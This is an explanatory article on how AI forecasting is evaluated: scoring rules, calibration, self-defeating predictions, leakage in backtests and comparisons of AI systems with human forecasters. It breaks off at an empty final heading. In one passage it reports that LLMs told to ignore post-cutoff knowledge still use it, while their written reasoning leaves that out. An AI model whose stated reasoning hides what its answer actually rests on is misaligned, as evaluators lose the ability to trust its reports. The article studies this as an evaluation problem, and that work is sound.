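# Can an AI system's predictions be evaluated when the predicted events are still to come or are prevented?

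## What does it take to check a prediction?

A forecast is a probability that someone gives to a stated event before learning the outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a patient returns to hospital within a month. Such forecasts are routine in weather and climate prediction, flood protection, finance, energy supply and preventive medicine. In recent years researchers have also begun to ask for forecasts from large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, which read a question together with any available evidence and return a probability. The methods for checking these probabilities come mostly from meteorology, where Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the best-known score in 1950. They apply to any forecaster, human or machine, as long as certain conditions hold.

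### Known, awaited and altered outcomes

A tester who already knows the outcome can grade a forecast immediately, if the forecaster does not know the outcome. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked an LLM whether the Trump administration would officially announce a suspension or termination of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. They gave it news articles dated up to January 15 and settled the question from later articles. The test's value depends on keeping later information from the forecaster. Any route by which that information gets through is called leakage.

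According to Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the gold standard is to ask the forecaster questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, wait until they resolve, and then score the answers. Their reservation is that the wait can last months or years.

A prediction is harder to check when the outcome has been altered, because waiting does not reveal what would have happened otherwise. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that leads policy makers to introduce social distancing or vaccination, which prevent many of the infections. Health authorities still publish a count when the date arrives, but it describes a population that took precautions. A forecast that makes itself wrong in this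 way is called self-defeating.

### What a question needs before it can resolve

Resolution means settling a forecasting question by what happened. It requires a question that two people who disagree about the future would settle the same way afterwards. Turtel and colleagues use the form "Will event E occur by resolution time s?" One of their questions is whether the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its March 2026 report, will put the annual rise in the US Consumer Price Index at 4.0% or more. This includes everything needed for resolution: an event with a threshold, a date, and the source whose figure counts. "Will inflation stay high?" has none of these, and a forecaster who gave it a probability of 80% could defend that forecast against almost any figure.

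Turtel and colleagues assign outcomes with a resolver that is not given the forecast, so the forecast cannot bias the resolver's decision. They also exclude questions that they cannot resolve unambiguously. But the questions that resolve clearly within a convenient period are only some of those people care about, and Paleka and colleagues warn that good scores on them may not carry over to the rest.

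Even when a question resolves clearly, the outcome is little evidence of how good a single forecast was. A forecaster who gives events a 70% chance expects three in ten of them not to happen, so one that doesn't happen is consistent with the forecast. One outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. *The Duality of Entropy/Extropy, and Completion of the Kullback Information Complex*, a paper on the theory of scoring, goes further, arguing that no probability forecast can be "wrong" because it only expresses an uncertain opinion in a precise form, though its quality can still be measured.

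An outcome shifts the evidence between rival forecasters, usually only a little. If an event happens, a forecaster who said 70% gave it 1.4 times the probability that a forecaster who said 50% did. If each makes ten such forecasts and seven of the events happen, the ratio rises only to about 2.3 to 1, and ten tosses of a fair coin produce seven or more heads about 17% of the time. A track record, the set of a forecaster's scored forecasts on resolved questions, therefore has to be fairly long to separate modest skill from luck.

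### Two ways to score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a single forecast it is (p − y)². Lower is better, and a forecast made with complete certainty scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong.

If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance and seven happen, each of those seven adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the total error, and each of the other three adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The total is 0.63 + 1.47 = 2.10, so the average is 0.21. A forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25 whatever happens, which is the figure that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives for an unskilled predictor.

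The original paper, Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, contains an example that is almost the reverse of this one, with ten forecasts and rain on three of the days. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his scores are double those on the present scale. A constant 30% forecast of rain scores 0.42 on his scale and 0.21 on the present one. The forecasts in his table, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19 on his scale, less than half the constant forecast's score.

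The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In the worked example, it is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 for each event that happened and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 for each that did not. The average is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for always saying 50%. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it 1%, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum, while the logarithmic score is 4.6. If the forecaster had said 0%, the logarithmic score would be infinite, and so would the forecaster's average, however good the other forecasts were. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the forecasting platforms Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the logarithmic score, respectively.

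Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that different scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. In practice the disagreement may be small. Turtel and colleagues trained the same LLM separately on five scoring rules. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.1648, and the version trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score. The log-trained version's Brier score was nearly as good, at 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 for the untrained model. Most of the improvement thus came from training on some sensible score, though the main comparison used only one training run per rule.

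### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

A single average does not measure calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To measure it, Turtel and colleagues sort forecasts into ten bins by probability and find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for a forecaster who cannot tell cases apart and 1 for a forecaster who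 ranks every event that happened above every event that did not.

The forecaster in the worked example has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Anyone who knows that seven in ten events of some kind happen can give each one a 70% chance and be right about the frequency, without helping the listener tell which ones will happen. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make the same point about forecasts taken from the historical climate record, which are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, the concentration of the forecast on particular outcomes.

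The table compares three forecasters on the same 100 questions. The predicted event happens in 70 of them. The third forecaster gives the event a 90% chance in 60 questions, and the event happens in 54 of those. It gives a 40% chance in the other 40, and the event happens in 16.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
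| Always 70% (the base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 40%, by case | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.79 |

The first two columns come from a standard decomposition, in which the Brier score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty in the questions themselves. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability occur. Discrimination here is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times its complement, in this case 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no forecaster can change it. Only the last forecaster has information about individual cases, and that information accounts for the whole improvement from 0.21 to 0.15. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that an equivalent split exists for every score of the "proper" kind described below, though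 it merges discrimination and uncertainty into one term called refinement.

A Brier score, where lower is better, is a poor measure of skill on its own because it also depends on how uncertain the questions are. If the events in a set happen only 5% of the time, a constant forecast of 5% scores 0.0475, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any particular case. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) therefore compares LLM scores with a constant forecast of the base rate for the same questions. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, four Claude models released in 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192 without access to a search engine, while the constant forecast scored about 0.216. The models' advantage is small, and memory may account for part of it, since three of the four had listed training cutoffs later than the earliest of those questions.

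A skill score expresses such a margin as 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast; University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains the calculation. The best of the four models has a skill score of about 0.15, where 0 means no improvement on the base rate and 1 means perfection. This makes the margin easier to interpret but does not make scores from different question sets directly comparable. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing scores directly only for exactly the same set of situations, because some places, seasons and subjects are easier to predict than others.

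### Why sincere reports score best

Brier was less concerned with measuring skill than with the behaviour a score encourages. Forecasters at the time could improve their scores by "hedging", which meant stating whatever would do well under the verification system instead of what they expected of the weather. A score that prevents this is now called a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it believes, and the rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

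For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability q and reports p. The score it expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the reported probability, and the squared term is smallest when p = q. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% instead adds (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 and brings the expected score to 0.25, the same as always reporting 50%. Honest reporting does not minimize every plausible score. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from claiming certainty.

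Measures of calibration or discrimination are not proper on their own either. A forecaster can be well calibrated by always forecasting the base rate. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows more generally that a family of discrimination measures is not proper, whereas the Brier score is.

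The guarantee applies to a forecaster's expected score, not to its chance of winning a contest. Paleka and colleagues describe a contest on US politics in which a forecaster thinks either candidate is equally likely to win the presidency. If it commits to one winner and makes every other answer fit that guess, it has perhaps a 50% chance of an outstanding result. That gives it a better chance of first place than a calibrated rival, even though its expected score is worse.

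A few years after Brier, John McCarthy, the computer scientist who later designed the programming language Lisp, developed the general theory. Waghmare and Ziegel credit his 1956 paper with the first clear statement of the principle. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as one of paying a weatherman so that "he will tell you his actual subjective probabilities". As Boeken and colleagues quote it, the 1956 paper also assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast "can influence the predicted event", a condition that is easy to overlook when the forecast is about weather.

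The proof above depends on this because it treats q as fixed while p varies. If reporting a higher p prompts someone to act in a way that lowers q, the report changes the probability it is scored against, and the sincere answer may no longer have the smallest expected penalty.

### Two possible outcomes, one observation

For each case, let Y0 be the outcome if nobody acts on the forecast and Y1 the outcome if somebody does, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. We observe Y1 if somebody acts and Y0 if nobody does, and the outcome we don't observe is called the counterfactual outcome. A warning is normally a statement about Y0, and the probability that Y0 equals 1 is called the untreated risk. Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, so for a rain forecast Y0 and Y1 are equal and either can be used for scoring.

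In a hospital, a patient's outcome without treatment (Y0) can differ from the outcome with treatment (Y1). Suppose a system predicts a 70% risk that a patient will deteriorate overnight without treatment. The doctors treat the patient, who remains stable. The records then show Y1 = 0, which is compatible with either value of Y0. If Y0 was 1, the treatment prevented the deterioration and the forecast's penalty should be 0.09. If Y0 was 0, the patient would have remained stable without treatment and the penalty should be 0.49.

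Adding more patients does not remove the difficulty. Suppose ten patients all have forecasts of 70% and all receive treatment. Seven would have deteriorated without it, and one deteriorates despite it. Against Y0, the forecasts score 0.21, as in the worked example. Against the hospital's recorded outcomes, they score 0.45, far worse than forecasting 50% for everyone. The records would be the same if only that one patient had ever been in danger.

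## Why is a test on past events weaker than a test on future ones?

A forecaster who answers in private has no influence on an election or a football match, so a tester can score the forecast against what happened. The tester can run a backtest, which uses past events and limits the forecaster to information from before them, or a live test, which uses questions whose answers nobody yet knows. A backtest produces scores within days, but whether they are worth as much as scores from a live test is a version of an old question in the philosophy of science.

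### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory gains more support from a successful prediction than from an equally close fit to facts its author already had. Peter Lipton argued that fitting a theory to known facts, which philosophers call accommodation, invites fudging, because a scientist who knows what result the theory has to produce can bend the theory until it does. A scientist can't do this when the result is unknown. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Hitchcock and Sober trace the difference to overfitting, which means fitting the chance features of a data set along with its pattern. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any ten measurements, even random ones, so the fit gives no reason to trust the curve on the eleventh. They hypothesize that accommodation is bad only when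 the scientist's methods fail to guard against overfitting.

*State of the field*, a review of the debate, describes a scientist who already has her data and pretends to have predicted them. The philosopher Michael Gardner likened such a lie to fabricating experimental results. That comparison makes sense only if predicting data supports a theory more than fitting the theory to known data, which philosophers call accommodation. Dellsén (2025) disagrees that it does in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*. He also notes that early writers commonly distinguished the two by whether the data or the hypothesis came first. Many later writers ask instead whether the scientist used the data to construct the theory.

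A backtest can be a genuine test by the later criterion. If a model's training text ends in June and an event happens in September, the event played no part in building the model, and it doesn't matter whether the tester asks in August or a year later. The weakness of backtests is therefore the practical difficulty of making sure that no information about September reached the forecaster.

Some of the philosophers' arguments apply to a trained model better than others. The argument about fudging applies to the model's developers, who may keep adjusting prompts and search tools until the score on old questions rises. That score then overstates how well the system will do on new ones. The argument from overfitting applies less clearly, because a close fit to the past does not by itself show that a model will forecast badly. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses machine-learning models that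 fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data, contrary to statistical intuition. A language model can also answer a question about the past correctly without any theory if its training text reports the outcome. Its answer then resembles the scientist's false claim in *State of the field*, though nobody need have intended to deceive.

### Questions that give away their answers

The choice of question can reveal information about the outcome before the forecaster has read anything. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She died in 2022, so a tester in 2025 can include the question with a known answer. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer must be "no", because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" yet.

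Questions of the form "Will this happen by some distant date?" leak information in the opposite direction. If "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" appears among questions that resolved by January 2024, the war must have started. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster that knew when they had resolved.

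These shares are small, but so are the differences that forecasting tests are meant to measure. A forecaster that answers such a question correctly with certainty, instead of giving 50%, improves its Brier score for that question from 0.25 to 0. If a tenth of the questions allow this, the average improves by 0.025. In the Polymarket test by Li, Li and Cong, the weakest of the four Claude models beat the constant base-rate forecast by 0.024.

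Testers can fix this by using a question only if they could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers. Under this rule, the question about the Queen can't be used until after her hundredth birthday in April 2026. The question about Sudan can't be used until 2036, although its answer is already known. The rule excludes many otherwise usable questions, especially those about distant dates.

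Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different flaw. Newspapers report what happened and seldom mention what did not. Paleka and colleagues quote one such question, whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought of asking it beforehand, so its existence suggests that the answer is "yes". They estimate, subjectively by their own account, that over 90% of the data set it comes from is similarly over-specific. The questions that are missing can leak information too. A company that closes early in the year gets little coverage afterwards, so a question writer working from the news is unlikely to ask about its third-quarter revenue, which would be zero.

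Paleka and colleagues tested how much such clues help by training a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from the same data set, then giving it later ones without news articles. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the same method reached only 55% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The small model could hardly have been forecasting world events, so most of its success on the news-based questions must have come from their wording and selection. Some question writers add altered versions of their questions that resolve the other way, which removes the excess of "yes" answers but not the implausible detail.

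Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, show how much filtering a cleaner set of questions requires. They started with more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles and kept 330 questions. One discarded question was which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. A model with web access inferred from November 2025 reports that it would be Mexico, so the question no longer tested forecasting in a test that began in late December. They also removed questions that models could answer confidently from material up to June 2025, and questions that models still got wrong with full web access in April 2026, because the recorded answers may have been wrong. After so much selection, a score measures how well a model forecasts the remaining questions, not the news in general.

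### Searches that reach past the date

Most serious AI forecasters search for evidence before they answer, and in a backtest the search must exclude anything written after the chosen date. The date filters in ordinary search engines don't ensure this, because publishers revise pages without changing the date on them, and sidebars and comments contain newer material. In a trial run by Goel and colleagues, an agent (a language model that can run searches and other tools) was forecasting the women's downhill at the 2026 Winter Olympics as if it were January 30. The search service Brave returned a page dated January 9 that listed all three medallists.

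A reader would recognize that page as a leak. A search engine's ranking of genuinely old pages can also reveal information about later events, and this is much harder to notice. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results on US politics, including one on how the Electoral College works. There was little reason to connect that date with US politics before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect that such rankings are leaks, but they cannot be certain because they cannot see how the search engine produced them.

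A tester can use another program to discard retrieved pages that mention later events, but some will get through. The filter can also bias the test in the forecaster's favour. An article that pointed to the wrong outcome before its publisher updated it would have misled a forecaster at the time. If the filter removes that article because the update mentions later events, the forecaster does better on the test than it would have done then.

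A frozen archive avoids revised pages by storing copies as they stood. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes how the company's agents collect 10,000 to 20,000 web pages about a question while it is still open. Later versions of the forecaster search only that collection. FutureSearch develops forecasting systems commercially, so it has an interest in the method's reputation, but the logic holds for any user because a page saved before the result existed can't contain it. The archive still needs a search tool, and a recent one can rank old pages using associations it learned from later material. Paleka and colleagues suggest matching plain words or using older ranking models, which somewhat reduces search quality. Goel and colleagues chose a model that finished training in mid-2025, before the events in their test.

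### What the model has already read

Using an archive does not change what a model learned in training. Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date when a model's training text supposedly ends, but its purpose is to tell users when answers may be out of date. Later text can enter when developers refine the model with users' feedback. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and by default the model denied knowing of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They accept that this could have been a good guess, since newspapers had discussed a possible November meeting in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the events tested. The model's release date gives a stricter limit, provided the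 developer does not change the model or its standing instructions afterwards.

Either rule leaves only a short period from which to draw events. FutureSearch estimates that a few months of events are usable, because a test reaching back a year or more would require an older and much weaker model. Paleka and colleagues also found that the gap between a model's cutoff and its release was shrinking. Testers may therefore be tempted to use older events and tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date.

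*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023 on nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. The answers to 201 of the questions were known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest of the questions resolved after the latest cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them.

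Li, Wang and colleagues have good evidence that the models' better scores on the earlier questions weren't simply due to those questions being easier. Early forecasts by people on Metaculus had Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of 0.011, while the models' difference was about 0.13. A comparison of two models also supports this. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model's training data to cover, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

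Reading a model's written reasoning is not a reliable way to detect leakage. An audit of models trained to reason at length before answering found that 98.8% of their explanations mentioned nothing after the imposed date. Yet under the instruction these models had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.086 compared with 0.064. An explanation can cite only historical averages and still end in a probability that reflects the remembered outcome. A tester looking for leakage therefore has to compare scores, as Li, Wang and colleagues did.

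Li, Li and Cong seem to have found the opposite. Across 3,000 Polymarket questions, each Claude model's scores before and after their dividing line differed by at most about 0.03, with no sharp drop in accuracy at the cutoff. But the questions treated as unseen begin before the listed cutoffs of three of the four models, which makes the comparison less reliable. Two older Qwen models, for which the study treats both periods as unseen, also scored 0.02 to 0.03 better on the later questions, so those questions may have been easier.

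The two studies are easier to reconcile if memory helps mainly with famous events. In the tournament questions, the gap that remained under the instruction was 0.111 for politics and geopolitics but only 0.010 for business. Li, Li and Cong likewise found the most heavily traded markets relatively easy for Claude before the cutoff and relatively hard after it. Leakage through memory may therefore be small in a test built from obscure markets and large in one built from elections and wars.

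### Models that stop at a date

The most thorough way to keep an outcome out of a model is to train it from scratch only on text from before the event. He, Lv and colleagues built a series of such models in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025). A follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), added versions that follow instructions, including one trained only on text up to 1999, which leaves more than two decades of events for testing. For *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a model only on text from before 1931 and measured how surprising later events were to it.

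In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. They also had to keep later knowledge out of the second stage of training, when developers teach a model to answer questions, because people or recent models normally write the example answers. Yan and colleagues had a recent model write them, but a checking program accepted only examples whose words all came from the source document or a fixed list of connecting words.

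Researchers can use a series like this to measure how much hindsight improves a model's predictions. Yan and colleagues asked the models whether each of about 61,000 news headlines from 2014 to 2024 was good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, and compared the answers with the next day's return. When each year's headlines were rated by the model whose training data ended the year before, a rise of one standard deviation in the rating went with a return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the difference was 0.330 points, so hindsight appears to have added about a sixth. Yan and colleagues also report a larger estimate of hindsight's effect, 0.264 points, for the part of the 2024 model's rating that the earlier model's rating does not contain. That estimate is probably too high, because any second model that misreads different headlines would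 add some information even without hindsight. On a similar task, He and colleagues called the bias modest. Judging whether a headline is good news depends mostly on understanding it, so a modest effect here is weak evidence about the effect on questions such as who won an election, which a model can answer from memory alone.

These models are also far weaker than the ones people want to evaluate. Yan and colleagues' models have 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and talkie has 13 billion. A developer cannot use the same method to remove later knowledge from a finished frontier model and would have to train a new one. A good result from one of these weaker models shows that text from before an event contained useful clues about it, but not how well a current model would have used them.

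### Two replays of recent events

Two studies from 2026 combine recent events with frozen archives. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replayed 216 yes-or-no markets from Polymarket. Its archive holds about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, and a forecaster could read only what users had written before a cutoff date set for each market. The cutoff was the day before the market closed, or January 31, 2026 for the many markets that closed after the archive ended. Nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered the questions both from training alone and after searching the archive, with five runs in each condition. All nine models date from before the test period.

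Searching the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain, 23%, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. The ninth model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, worsened from 0.256 to 0.318, and Ye and colleagues suspect that its long chains of reasoning crowded out the evidence. Searching helped most on sports and awards and did the most harm on entertainment. Many of the entertainment markets were about whether a certain song would top the Billboard chart that week, and nearly all of those resolved "no". The models mostly stayed near that base rate without the archive, but raised their probabilities when they searched it and found fans' excitement about the song.

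The average gain that Ye and colleagues found is probably larger than it would be on ordinary markets, because of how they chose their markets. A language model searched the archive for evidence on both sides of each market, and they kept only markets for which it judged that the archive strongly supported the side that won. They wanted questions on which a search could find something useful. But this rule uses the outcome to select cases in which the available discussion pointed the right way, and a forecaster facing an open question can't be sure that it does. So although the study prevents search results from leaking the outcome, information about the outcome still enters through the selection of questions.

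Ye and colleagues also balanced the outcomes, keeping 106 markets that resolved "yes" and 110 that resolved "no", although 83% of the resolved markets in their pool had ended in "no". A forecaster that gave every market a 17% chance of "yes" would score about 0.14 on the full pool and about 0.35 on the balanced set. Because the balanced test penalizes forecasters for using the base rate, its scores are more useful for comparing a model with and without the archive than for estimating how well either version would do in use.

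FutureSim, by contrast, requires its agents to keep their forecasts up to date. It replays late December 2025 to the end of March 2026 one day at a time, releasing each day's news from an archive of 7.4 million articles. The agents may revise their forecasts until a question resolves. They have to propose possible answers themselves, such as the name of Nepal's next prime minister, and attach a probability to each. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, put the correct answer first on 25% of the questions. The open-weight models, running in the software their developers recommend, scored worse overall than an agent that made no forecasts.

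Goel and colleagues could replay the same three months with one component changed to find out what contributed to the result, which is impossible in a live test. When they stopped new articles from arriving, the accuracy of GPT-5.5 fell from about 25% to 18%. When they instead asked it each question afresh one day before resolution, with the same news available, accuracy rose to 31%. The agent in the original replay had evidently not revised its earlier forecasts enough.

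### What a clean backtest can establish

Backtests are strongest when used for controlled comparison. If two systems receive the same questions and the same archive, and neither was trained on text containing the answers, a difference in their scores is evidence of a difference between the systems, though a finite sample leaves some uncertainty. Small leaks need not spoil the comparison if both systems benefit equally. But Paleka and colleagues note that some systems may exploit a flaw more than others, which would change their ranking. They give reasons to distrust the scores others have published, but have no proof that removing the flaws would lower them.

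Even a perfectly sealed test would cover only a short and particular stretch of history, in which one lucky guess about an election can look like skill on many questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods with different starting dates, which isn't possible for a model with only a few usable months. Success on short-range forecasts also may not carry over to long-range ones. FutureSearch says its own questions last only months, while its forecasts of company results extend five years or more, and it advises readers not to treat accuracy on the questions as accuracy on the company forecasts.

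A clean set of questions also becomes a weaker test as developers reuse it. Each time they choose the version of a system that did best on the same questions, they fit the system a little more to the known outcomes, and prediction gradually becomes accommodation. Goel and colleagues guarded against this by developing their software on questions from May to August 2025 and testing it on questions from 2026. This protects the test only until other developers begin tuning their systems to the 2026 questions.

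As Goel and colleagues acknowledge, the replay method also works only for forecasts that do not influence the events. If an agent's warning would have led someone to act, the archive shows only what happened without the warning, and the tester would have to simulate what would have happened with it. A live test does not remove this difficulty, but no record of the outcome can leak into the test, because none exists yet. A model can still copy forecasts that people have already published.

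## What do tests on open questions show about AI forecasters?

Two ongoing tests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, compare AI systems with skilled human forecasters on open questions. The humans won clearly on FutureEval in mid-2025 and still led on ForecastBench in April 2026. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems had come so close that neither test could distinguish their performance from the humans'. The significance of this result depends largely on how the organizers choose the questions and the human forecasters.

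### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has 500 questions in each round. Half are "market questions", which the institute takes from the platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A program generates the other half, the "dataset questions", by applying fixed templates to published series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events.

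In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reconstructed the scoring from the benchmark's public code and data. The institute fixes the questions ten days before forecasts are due and attaches that day's market price to each market question. Entrants give one probability for a market question and up to eight for a dataset question. They must cover at least 95% of the questions, and the scoring program enters 50% wherever a forecast is missing. It scores forecasts as the questions resolve, which takes from a week to ten years. A new system waits 50 days before it joins the main leaderboard. Until then it can appear on a preliminary board, which uses only dataset questions.

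The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who gave their forecasts once, on July 21, 2024. Their round included 90 market questions, of which 57 had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems now on the leaderboard answered later questions, so the institute adjusts for differences in difficulty. For market questions, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market price scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The institute calculates an AI system's adjusted score in the same way, using the questions that system answered, and compares it with the superforecasters' score.

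The leaderboard displays these results on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is the score for always forecasting 50%. The conversion also depends on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, which changes as more of them resolve. The superforecasters' displayed market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their adjusted score had not changed. Readers can therefore compare two entries' scores on the same day, but not one entry's April score with another's August score.

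### How FutureEval works

For FutureEval, Metaculus collects new human forecasts each time it compares people with machines. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament held from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots (programs that submit forecasts automatically) competed. Metaculus released a new question every two hours and closed each one to the bots after an hour and a half. It chose questions that would resolve within months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. It annulled 30 of the 327 questions and scored the other 297.

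Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track records and the clarity of their reasoning, answered a random sample of 100 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days and could not see the professionals' forecasts. One question turned out to be ambiguous, which left 99 for the comparison.

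Metaculus compares a team of professionals with a team of ten bots, using each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. It picks the ten from 173 bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer. If it picked and judged the bots on the same questions, lucky bots would look better than they are.

The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of b/p, where b is the probability the bot team gave the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. For example, the score on a yes-or-no question is about −20 if the professionals gave the actual outcome 61% and the bots gave it 50%.

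### The professionals' shrinking lead

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals finished ahead again, by an average of 0.26 points a question. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was 20.03 points.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
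| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (worked out from the p-value) |

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally accurate in the long run, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would appear about 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that the teams are equally accurate. The p-value implies a standard error of roughly 3.2 points, so the data are also compatible with a lead of several points for either team. Metaculus warned against reading its similar spring result as a tie.

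The improvement since 2025 is much better established than the current ranking. The intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, and the change is about four times its standard error. The questions and the bots differed between the two tournaments, but the professionals answered the same questions as the bots in each, so easier questions alone would not explain the improvement.

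The result applies only to a team of the strongest bots. When Wilson combined all 274 summer entrants into one team, that team lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. In summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, compared with nine of ten in spring. An average score also doesn't show which side did better on most questions. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

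In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027. It tracks progress by running major models with one standard prompt, but bots built specially for forecasting now do better. The best standard-prompt bot ranked second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Much of the recent gain therefore seems to come from software added around the model to search for evidence and combine several forecasts.

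### Parity with people from 2024

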